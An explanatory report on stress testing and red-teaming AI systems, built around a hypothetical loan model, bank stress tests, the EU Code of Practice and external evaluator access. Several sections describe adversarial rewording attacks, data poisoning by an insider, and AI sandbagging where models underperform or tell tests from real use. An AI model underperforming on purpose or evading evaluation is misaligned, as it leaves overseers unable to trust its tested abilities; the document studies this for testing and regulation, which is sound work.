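E = 5.2 + 3.1t + 0.45t²

E reaches 7 per cent when t is about 0.54, so the model fails in any recession of this type that is more than about 54 per cent as deep as the severe one. At that point about 18 per cent of good borrowers have interrupted incomes, compared with 25 per cent in the sensitivity test. The smallest shift that makes the model fail therefore depends on which factors the tester allows to move, and a report that gives the breaking point should list the ones that moved.

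The provider could defend the mild recession by showing that it resembles the average of recent downturns, and is therefore what borrowers will most likely face while the model is on sale. A supervisor could defend the severe one by showing that it resembles the worst downturn in forty years, when wrongful refusals would do the most damage. Both arguments are reasonable, but the model passes the mild test and fails the severe one, even though the pass mark is the same. The reverse test leaves less to argue about, because the two sides only need to agree on whether a recession beyond the breaking point is likely enough to plan for, rather than on a whole scenario.

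Some of the numbers in the table are also easier to obtain than others. The provider can change the share of interrupted incomes by drawing more of those borrowers from its past loans. Error rates are harder, because a refusal is only wrong if the applicant would have repaid. Lowering someone's income in the file shows whether the model would now refuse that person, but not whether the person would have repaid on the lower income. For that, the provider needs loan outcomes from an actual recession or an economic model that estimates them. Old records include only the people lenders accepted at the time, so the severe result will be partly measured and partly assumed, and the signed test report should identify each part.

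### Faults, overload and repetition

The population of applicants can shift because of a recession, or because the bank starts lending in another region or buys a lender with younger customers. Other stresses leave the applicants the same but disturb the data or the system.

The effect of missing inputs depends on how the gaps are distributed as well as how many there are. A tester who blanks a random third of the income fields spreads the errors across all applicants. If the same share of fields is empty but the gaps affect people whose employers do not report pay electronically, most of the errors may fall on the staff of small firms. Corrupted inputs are often worse, because the software can detect an empty field but not a plausible wrong value, such as one that can result when a credit bureau merges the records of two people with the same name.

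Heavy load can change a loan model's decisions by causing missing inputs. If the credit bureau's server slows down on a busy day, requests for repayment histories may time out, and the loan software may insert a default value instead. An applicant could then be refused on a busy day but accepted on a quiet one. To check for this, testers can send applications at several times the peak rate and compare the decisions and response times with those from a quiet day.

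Testers can also disconnect the credit bureau altogether. The system may then stop, send applications to a loan officer, or continue to score them without credit histories. Accuracy is the wrong pass criterion for this test, because stopping produces no decisions to measure and may still be the safest of the three responses. Testers have to decide beforehand which response is acceptable and for how long.

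Repeating a test matters more for language models than for conventional scoring models. A conventional model normally gives the same score for the same numbers, but a language model that reads bank statements may answer differently the second time, or when someone rephrases the request.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this for 18 recent models with tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 tasks, each in four closely related versions, and each model attempted every version six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when a task counted as correct only if the model got all four versions right on four tries each, 16 answers in total.

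Occasional errors lower the stricter score sharply. If a model answers a version correctly c times out of six, the probability that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One wrong answer out of six gives 5/15, or one third. The researchers multiply the results for the four versions, so one wrong answer cuts the task's score by two thirds. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

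If errors occurred independently and at the same rate on every question, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The best models did much better because their errors cluster on particular prompts. Clustering should make faults easier to find, but a tester needs to try several wordings. Among the 12 best models, most tasks with any failures had them in only one of the four versions, so someone who tried a single wording would often have chosen one that worked.

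Neither the single-try score nor the stricter one estimates how often these models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But comparing the scores shows that the number of repetitions is a choice of severity, like the depth of the recession in a bank stress test. With a pass mark of 95 per cent, the five best models would all pass on single tries and all fail on the stricter score. The single-try score may be the fairer test of an assistant whose work a loan officer checks, but the stricter score, which measures consistency, is better suited to a system that reads thousands of bank statements unattended.

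For AI agents, the severity of a test also depends on the length of the task. Nagaraj and Lee write the probability of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the risk at each step and T is the number of steps before anyone reviews the work. If h is 0.1 per cent, the probability is about 5 per cent after 50 steps and 39 per cent after 500. The formula assumes that the risk is constant and the steps are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but a test of short tasks would still be a poor guide to the risk in long ones.

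### How experts turn uses into scenarios

Lenders already know to worry about a recession, but for newer uses of AI, somebody has to work out what could go wrong before anyone can decide how severe the test scenario should be. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, tried to make this work repeatable in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*. They asked 17 experts in American financial services to describe their most important uses of AI on a worksheet, which covered the use, the sector, the people affected, the intended outcomes, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures of success.

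The experts supplied six uses: cyber defence, software development, combining information about financial crime, filing reports of suspicious activity, drafting credit memos, and supporting call-centre staff. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to expand these into 107 scenarios in three steps. It first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then the users, benefits, risks and metrics, and finally a narrative and an objective for the testers. The researchers reviewed the output after each step so that a mistaken title would not become a detailed but useless scenario. Two members of the team checked all the scenarios.

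Checking each step is a sensible way to catch unrealistic scenarios, but it is less likely to reveal missing ones, since reviewers see only what the model wrote. The starting list also had gaps. All six uses were internal to the firms, although the experts repeatedly said that the industry "can't get it wrong" with customers. Nobody proposed a model that directly refuses loans, although studying one would have been more useful for customers than studying another tool for programmers. Choong and colleagues acknowledge that the list is a small sample, and that they have not formally tested with experts their checklist for deciding whether a scenario is ready to use.

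Their scenarios also do not set a level of severity. A scenario about credit memos can specify who uses the system, what might go wrong and what to measure, but the tester must still decide how many of the borrower's accounts are missing or contradictory.

One way to decide how severe a test should be is to start from the possible harm. Goel, in *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services*, reports on an April 2026 workshop of more than 30 people from banks, regulators and universities, run by the Alan Turing Institute with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Panellists who had led model-risk teams at large firms said that how much testing is enough depends on the worst case for each use, and that in some settings even 5 per cent errors could be huge. In an anonymous poll, participants rated stress tests and adversarial tests as more informative than benchmarks or sandbox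 trials about how AI agents would behave in use. They also expected financial firms, regulators and academics to disagree most about what counts as sufficient evidence. The group polled was small and invited, but it included the people who would have to agree on a test's severity.

### Bank stress tests as a regulatory model

In banking, the regulator usually designs the stress test and decides how severe it is. Judge describes the normal procedure in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study for Microsoft. The regulator writes one or more adverse scenarios, typically a deep recession with rising unemployment and falling asset prices. The bank supplies its data, and the regulator uses its own model to estimate how the bank would fare. If the bank would have too little capital left, the regulator usually makes it build up more by giving up dividends or share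 buybacks. Banks also run their own tests, which help supervisors judge how well they manage risk.

Under the AI Act, the provider of the loan model does all of this work itself, and an authority that objects later is reviewing the provider's test rather than running its own.

The first American tests took place in early 2009, during the financial crisis. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recounts how regulators tested 19 large institutions against a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected and a further severe fall in house prices. They included the fall because investors feared housing losses most. Ten institutions had to raise a combined $75 billion within six months, and nine found private money. Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, was at the US Treasury at the time, so this is partly a participant's account of a success.

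According to Judge, investors could believe the results mainly because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed the test and could not raise enough money privately. Regulators are usually reluctant to announce bad news about a bank if they cannot contain the damage, because the announcement itself may cause a panic. The public money allowed regulators to run a hard test and publish the results.

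AI supervisors could face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose half of a country's lenders used the loan model and a supervisor found that it failed badly in a recession. Unless those lenders had another model or enough loan officers to take over, withdrawing it would stop much of the country's lending. Without such a fallback, the supervisor would have a reason to choose a gentler scenario or keep quiet about the result. Requiring lenders to maintain a substitute might therefore improve the test's credibility more than a cleverer scenario would.

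After the crisis, the Federal Reserve began setting severity partly by rule. According to Barr, unemployment in its scenario normally has to peak at 10 per cent or more. The scenario therefore includes a rise of at least six points if actual unemployment is 4 per cent, but at least three if it is 7 per cent. This makes the test relatively harder in good times, when borrowers look safest. Feldberg (2024), a former Federal Reserve analyst, told a US House committee that tests should be countercyclical and use multiple scenarios. The provider of the loan model could copy the Federal Reserve's rule by defining a severe recession as one with 25 per cent of incomes interrupted, instead of, say, double the current share.

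The Federal Reserve and the banks have also fought over how much of the test to publish. In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve over parts of the test they called opaque. The Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment. Barr voted against the change, which he compares to handing out the exam questions in advance. He cites the late 2010s, when some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the test. The contracts reduced the banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but would have become too expensive to renew once a real recession began.

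*What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead concludes that banks have not substantially gamed the tests. The disagreement is partly about degree, since Barr says that supervisors eventually dealt with the contracts. The post adds that the tests seem to have restored confidence, but that it is hard to prove they prevent crises.

The banks have a fair complaint, because a company cannot properly contest a result without knowing how the regulator reached it. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) favours more disclosure but warns that there can be too much, because banks behave strategically. The danger is greater for AI, since a provider could train its model on published test cases and improve the score without improving anything else. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the others private. An AI regulator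 could similarly publish the type of scenario, its severity and the pass mark, but withhold the individual cases.

### What AI has in place of capital

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank with €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12 per cent. If it loses €5 billion in the stress scenario and its assets otherwise stay the same, the ratio falls to roughly 7 per cent. Losses of any kind, whether from mortgages or trades, reduce the same capital, so the regulator can set one pass mark, compare banks with each other, and tell a bank that falls short how much capital it needs to add.

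Most uses of AI have no equivalent measure. The loan model could refuse good borrowers, treat two groups unequally or expose private records, and there is no accepted rate for converting one harm into another. The bank's capital covers losses on loans that the model should not have approved, which protects the bank and its depositors but does nothing for applicants who were wrongly refused.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital. Capital works because losses can be measured in a common unit, any part of it can absorb any loss, and later income can replace lost money. An agent's harms have no common unit, and its safeguards cannot replace one another, since hiring more reviewers does not make a deleted database recoverable. Some harm is also permanent, because nobody can recall leaked data. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the only effective protection against irreversible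 harm is to make the harmful action impossible beforehand.

The proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action. That is realistic for an agent that sends money within seconds, but much less so for one whose payments wait overnight for approval. The broader point about units does not depend on this assumption and is the more serious obstacle to copying bank tests.

A regulator could still copy the procedure used for banks without a common measure of harm. It could write scenarios, run its own test, prepare for a failure and set a separate pass mark for each type of harm. But it would lose the simple remedy available in banking, where a bank that falls short can retain its profits until it has enough capital. A provider whose model passes on wrongful refusals but fails on equal treatment has no equivalent of capital to add, so it has to change the model or restrict its use.

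### The British dispute over AI stress tests

"AI stress testing" can mean testing an AI system, as in the loan example, or testing banks and markets that use AI. In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the second kind. It accused the financial authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI and recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told the inquiry that such tests could be "extremely valuable", according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*.

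The Bank replied on 1 April in a letter from its deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Breeden rejected the description "wait and see" but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable tools for understanding AI. The letter listed work already under way:

- The Bank was analysing how investment in AI and its adoption might affect the economy and financial markets.
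- It was adding AI scenarios to its tests of cyber security and operations.
- With foreign counterparts, it was working on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when they might all react in the same way and make a market fall worse.

Breeden did not promise a separate AI stress test. The letter said that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, the FCA's reply emphasised its contact with firms and a sandbox where they can experiment with AI. So the Bank and the committee agreed that such tests were useful, but differed over whether AI needed its own test and how soon.

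The Bank has since moved some way towards the committee's position. In October, Bloomberg reported that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, which tests how banks, insurers and investors affect each other in a crisis. A person familiar with the matter said no decision had been made (carried by Claims Journal as *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies as part of a wider recession.

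In November, the Bank confirmed that its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test would include a scenario involving the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how firms respond to disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 per cent of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of such models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

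The Bank has not yet committed to a dedicated test of market shocks, which the committee had asked about. The 2027 exercise may also put less pressure on firms than a capital test does. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the series as exploratory and participation as voluntary, whereas a poor result in a capital test can stop a bank from paying dividends.

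None of these exercises would show whether the loan model treats applicants properly. A bank could restore its payments within hours of an AI-assisted attack and still wrongly refuse good borrowers. Conversely, a model can pass its own test at every bank and still cause trouble across the market. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 7 per cent of good borrowers. If their errors were independent, all five would refuse fewer than two good borrowers in a million. If they use the same model, with the same data and cut-off, they all refuse the same 7 per cent, who then cannot borrow anywhere. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about agents built on a shared model, whose common faults do not average out as more firms adopt them. Neither the provider's own test nor any single bank's would reveal this, so a supervisor would have to collect decisions from all five lenders and compare them.

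## How adversarial tests are run, by whom and with what access

The result of an adversarial test depends heavily on who runs it, what they are allowed to see and how long they have. A provider that wants to use the result as evidence has to plan and record these conditions.

### From threat model to retest

The plan starts with a threat model, which states who might attack the system, with what skill, access and aim. The provider of the loan model might list four attackers:

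| Attacker | Access | Skill | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest broker | Submits applications and sees the decisions | Knows lending, but not machine learning | Commission on loans the bank should refuse |
| Fraud ring | Many accounts, and software that varies the applications | Some programming | Loans that nobody intends to repay |
| Insider at the credit bureau | Can alter repayment histories | Knows the records well | Payment from people who have defaulted |
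| Rival company | Buys the product legally | Expert in machine learning | A copy of the model |

Each attacker requires a different test. A tester playing the broker needs a broker's account and some knowledge of lending, while a tester playing the insider has to corrupt training records and retrain the model. A provider that tests only against brokers cannot claim that the system resists data poisoning, even if every simulated broker attack fails.

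The provider then chooses the testers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of earlier exercises, found three types of team: crowdsourced workers, experts, and language models prompted or trained to attack. For the loan model, former brokers might make better testers than engineers, who may not know which job titles lenders favour.

Testers' access and resources depend on the type of team. Crowdsourced testers usually reach the model only through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers, and the organisers limit their time. Experts mostly use an API too, although some providers give them a version of the model without safety guardrails. When language models do the testing, the main limits are the number of prompts and the computing power.

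Extra access can make up for a shortage of time. A broker may have years to learn how a loan model behaves, while a tester may have three weeks. To compensate, the provider could show the tester the exact probability of default, which brokers never see. The provider should then disclose this access in the test report, because a tester's success with it does not prove that an ordinary broker could do the same.

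Testers record the input, the output, the model version and the access they had for every attempt. A supervisor could not tell from a list of successes alone whether 12 successful attacks took 20 attempts or 20,000.

After the test, the provider fixes what it can and tests again. Suppose the broker succeeded by calling an unemployed applicant a "consultant", and the provider responds by making the model ignore that word. Replaying the old attack will show that the fix works against "consultant", but a new tester might succeed with "adviser". The retest therefore needs new attacks as well as replays. It should also repeat the ordinary accuracy test, because the fix may have made the model reject honest consultants. Some organisations in the review ran only one round, so they could not check whether a fix worked.

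### Manual, automated and adaptive testing

In manual testing, people write the attacks, while in automated testing a program either sends them from a fixed list or generates new ones. Either kind of test can be adaptive, meaning that the attacker uses each response to choose the next attempt.

Suppose a loan application has six fields, and a broker can word each one in five plausible ways. That makes 5⁶, or 15,625, versions of the same application. A program with a fixed list of 25 versions would try 0.16 per cent of them.

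An adaptive tester who can see the estimated probability of default would get much further with 25 submissions. The tester submits one version, tries the four other wordings of each of the six fields, changing one field at a time (1 + 6 × 4 = 25), and then combines the best wording of each. This works if the fields affect the estimate roughly independently.

It works much less well if the tester sees only "accepted" or "refused". Because the bank's cut-off is 8 per cent, a wording that lowers the estimate from 11 to 10 per cent still produces a refusal, and the tester cannot tell that it helped. Hiding the estimate from brokers is therefore a modest defence.

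A program could also submit all 15,625 versions overnight, which no human team would do, but it would vary only the six fields its author had thought of. A person might notice a problem outside those fields, such as the form accepting two contradictory applications from the same address. Automated tests are best at covering known weaknesses and repeating the same checks on every new version of the system. People are better at finding new types of weakness and recognising harmful results that a program would not flag, but they get tired and can try only a small share of the possibilities.

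In *Organization Matters*, a 2025 interview study, 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the complaint about accuracy may be out of date. One tester had already automated part of the work. He used scripts to collect false information from the web and had ChatGPT rewrite single items in many versions, which gave a small team enough material for a large test.

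### Why two competent teams can report different things

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the results of red teaming are affected by the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and its access to tools. Two good teams could differ on all four and give a supervisor quite different findings about the same loan model.

A team of former brokers would probably find ways to get bad loans approved, while a team from a consumer group would look for good borrowers whom the model refuses. A team given a second round of testing could attack the provider's fixes. With software for varying applications, a team could try thousands of wordings instead of perhaps a few dozen.

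Two teams using the same attack can report different success rates if they make different numbers of attempts. Suppose each rewording of a weak application has a 2 per cent chance of getting it approved. A team that tries one rewording of each application will report a success rate of about 2 per cent. A team that tries up to 40 rewordings of each will succeed with 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent, of the applications, if the attempts are independent. The higher figure is closer to what a persistent broker could achieve, while the lower one is closer to what the bank would see if brokers gave up after one refusal.

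*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 manual and automated red-teaming exercises and found that their instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including their length, how precisely they described the risk, and what they allowed testers to do.

They then ran a simulation that varied the instructions but kept the attacking model, its method and its settings the same. They combined five real templates with three areas of risk and three levels of detail to make 45 sets of instructions. The attacking model used each set against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, or an average of 100 for each pairing of instructions and target.

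The researchers conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and that results reported without them are "uninterpretable". The second claim is right for a success rate or a count of harms, but too strong for a single successful attack. If a tester gets an unemployed applicant approved as a consultant, the bank has a problem whatever the instructions were. The experiment also used a model as the attacker, and human testers may follow instructions less closely.

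### Red teaming inside organisations

The people who commission a test can also influence what it finds. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming on generative AI or worked closely with it. They included company employees, outsourced testers, product managers and university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

Eleven participants described red teaming that began after the software had been built, and four described it starting just before release. Serious findings were unwelcome by then. One outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders (the blue team) win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into weather-prediction software and paused the sensors that fed it. The company's leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

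The red teams were often weak as well as late. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who would have needed some courage to insist that a product was not ready.

Working closely with the developers caused a different problem. One researcher said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults in that training, which makes their attacks predictable. A manager on another project told testers to avoid any method already documented online, saying the engineers would have fixed it. That may have encouraged new ideas, but it also meant nobody checked whether the engineers had done so.

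The study also describes how teams come to do only the minimum a regulator sets. A crisis-management expert who tested a government chatbot received an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Testers at a social media company each monitored their own share of a keyword list and discussed little else. An engineer at an online shopping company said it would aim to be "the second least" compliant firm in the industry, because regulators would probably punish only the worst.

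A sample of 17, partly recruited through the participants' own contacts, cannot show how common any of this is, and the keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation in particular. The incentives are less specific to China, since a European provider with a set launch date would also find it expensive to discover a design flaw a week before launch.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed rules on who should test and with what resources. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, gives providers of models with systemic risk a way to comply with Article 55. The chapter does not apply to the loan model.

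Signing the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is voluntary. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to have a high level of scientific rigour, so that another team could reproduce the results. Testers must also use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as giving it more computing time, better tools or extra training.

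Testers must put in at least as much effort as the people who might misuse the model in the provider's own risk scenarios. If the provider is worried about a skilled criminal group, it cannot rely on testers who type in a few questions and accept the first refusal. This requirement also gives the provider an incentive to assume less skilled attackers, since that lowers the minimum effort.

Testers often give a model a fair chance by letting it try several times. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions results that count a task as solved if any of five tries succeeds. The stricter score in *Humanity's First Exam* required every try to be right. That rule suits a test of usefulness, because a useful assistant has to be right every time. One success is enough in a test for dangerous capabilities, since a criminal may need only one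 working answer.

Testers also have to minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Appendix 3 also requires tests of the provider's safeguards, including under attack. The provider must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely they are to become less effective. Safeguards can become less effective when someone publishes a better method of attack.

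The test team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The appendix lists three indications of this, any one of which is enough: a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a relevant field. A team that tests for help with biological weapons would need someone who understands biology as well as someone who understands language models.

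The provider must give the team adequate staff, computing power, engineering help and suitable access. Where appropriate, this access includes the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safety measures. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. In practice, external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

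The provider reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how testers ran and scored each evaluation, how they drew out the model's abilities, and what access and resources they had. This should help the AI Office work out why two testing teams reach different conclusions.

It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples will usually miss a rare failure. If 1 per cent of outputs are harmful, there is a 95 per cent chance that all five will be harmless (0.99⁵). But the provider must add any output that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

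### When a provider can do without an external evaluator

Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must engage qualified independent external evaluators as well as running its own tests. There are two exemptions.

The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment and had its report sent to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

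The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the risk.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The provider knows of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

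This saves evaluators from repeating their work on every small or cheap version of an existing model. It should not exempt a provider's most capable new model, which would normally score higher than the reference. The third condition is the weak point, because a provider may not know of a new weakness until someone looks for it. For example, a model could have the same capabilities as its predecessor but be easier to prompt into harmful uses of them.

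An older reference model may never have had an external evaluation under the Code. If it later loses its reference status, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped.

The second exemption applies when a provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The appendix sets neither the size of this allowance nor a minimum fee for the evaluator. A provider could therefore make an unattractive offer, receive no suitable replies and release the model with a slightly larger safety margin.

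A provider that uses either exemption must justify it in its report to the AI Office. For the second exemption, the AI Office should ask for the terms of the offer as well as the number of applicants.

### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

The Code requires "adequate" access without saying exactly what that means for each type of test. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below:

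| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Sends requests and reads the answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training | System prompt, details of safeguards, and the provider's statements about its own tests; at least 20 business days | Whether there are obvious weaknesses; only basic assurance |
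| AL2, grey-box | Can also retrain the model on chosen data, and see word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Detailed descriptions of the provider's test methods; at least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do and where its safeguards are weak |
| AL3, white-box | Can also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | Whether the model has hidden abilities, and whether the provider's own results hold up |

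AL1 gives testers more access than an ordinary customer has. If the public version of a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester learns that the safeguard held, but not whether the model could have helped. Testing a version without safety training can show whether it could. The difference between the two versions' results shows how much the provider relies on its safeguards.

AL2 is particularly useful for rare outputs. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a harmful answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the model will give that answer on average once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. A tester with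 access to the probabilities can calculate how often it will occur. This works only for answers the tester has thought of, and a real harmful answer would be much longer and could take many forms.

Retraining a model on chosen data can also bring out abilities that prompts do not. This test is especially relevant if customers will be able to retrain the model, since they could remove its safeguards by doing so.

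With AL3 (white-box) access, a tester can look inside the model for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. Charnock and colleagues say that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed commercial models, so the evidence that these methods are useful comes from models that anyone can download.

Charnock and colleagues think the three levels correspond to the Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They regard AL1 as the minimum and think companies could already offer AL2. The Code can also be read more strictly, because Appendix 3 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation and mentions a model's internal workings as something testers may need. If retraining is part of the state of the art, AL1 may not be enough for a new and more capable model. The researchers accept that the Code is open to interpretation and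 that companies may give more access in private than they have disclosed.

More access does not help much if testers have no time to use it. A tester who receives a model's full training records on Monday and has to report on Friday will probably leave most of them unread. But access to the model's word probabilities can save time, because testers can then make a precise estimate from fewer samples.

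### Industry objections and the case for independence

AI companies have practical objections to wider external testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, points out that few outside organisations can test these models rigorously and securely. It adds that assessors design and analyse their tests differently because technical standards are lacking. A company could reasonably worry that two evaluators would reach different conclusions for reasons unrelated to its model.

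Security is another concern. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator with access to word probabilities might work out a model's size and structure, and that an evaluator with several clients could carry knowledge from one company to another. A leaked list of successful attacks would help real attackers. Long evaluations also take up employees' time and may delay a release. If the company keeps changing the model during the evaluation, the evaluators may test a version that nobody will use.

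One argument for independent testing is that companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own systems. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outsiders also use different methods and may notice what the company's own testers have missed. If they keep access to the same version of a system, they can reproduce a result, which makes it harder for a company to publish only its best run.

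Most of the objections are about how to arrange external testing, and other industries have dealt with similar ones. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, secure rooms at the company and a single staff contact for the evaluators. They also argue that the benefits might outweigh the costs because companies already invite outside assessments that no law requires. That argument is weaker, because a company that volunteers can choose the evaluator, the access and the timetable. The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve quickly, although steady legal demand for their work would give more people a reason to enter the field.

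Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee independence either. Both the tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win and the tester whose attacks on the weather software were stopped worked for outsourcing firms. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one provider may be about as cautious as that provider's own employees.

The AI Office held an online workshop on this problem on 15 July 2026, with experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the Office chose participants for their experience of high-quality evaluations or their work on governance. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the outcome.

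The AI Office proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Under the proposal, evaluators should have expertise in the risk and the skills to evaluate it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants were broadly positive but asked for clarifications, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The AI Office describes its views as provisional. Scoring independence would add to Appendix 3.5, which lists expertise, information security and confidentiality as qualifications but does not address who pays the evaluator. The workshop did not cover the experts the Commission may appoint for its own tests.

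The Code already protects evaluators in some ways. A provider may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission, so it cannot use them to train the model to pass. After a model's release, the provider must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules when testing it, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

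The AI Office is now considering a closer arrangement. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited experts to a January workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's, including to staff, documents and internal models, over an extended period. Evaluators could learn things they couldn't learn through an API, such as whether employees had raised concerns about a test. They could also become too friendly with the people they assess, or start to think like them, as the red teamers in China did. The AI Office has asked whether evaluators should rotate and observe a cooling-off period, and on what grounds a provider may delay or black out parts of their reports.

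### Harms that an attack does not reach

Even a skilled and independent team can find only the harms its method can detect. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler and colleagues (2023) argue that red teaming cannot assess harms that arise in social settings. A tester can show that the loan model refuses a reliable borrower, but not whether that borrower then turns to an illegal lender or neighbours hear of the refusal and stop applying.

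*Organization Matters* offers some support for this. When asked whom they were trying to protect, red teamers gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to the customers of one shopping platform. Few used any research on users. One participant worked on an AI system for psychological therapy, for which psychologists had supplied standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI system sent them, a problem that an attacker would have had no reason to regard as a weakness.

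Defenders of red teaming usually describe it as one tool among several, and the title of Friedler and colleagues' paper is compatible with that view. The Code takes the same approach, listing red teaming alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It also suggests interviews, surveys and community consultations as other sources of information.

This answers the objection only if providers use the other tools as well. A company that leaves red teaming until the last week is unlikely to have time for a survey, and a successful attack is much easier to document in a test report than a gradual loss of trust. To find out what happens to people the loan model refuses, the bank would have to ask them, perhaps by interviewing a sample six months after the decision.

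## Deciding what counts as a failure

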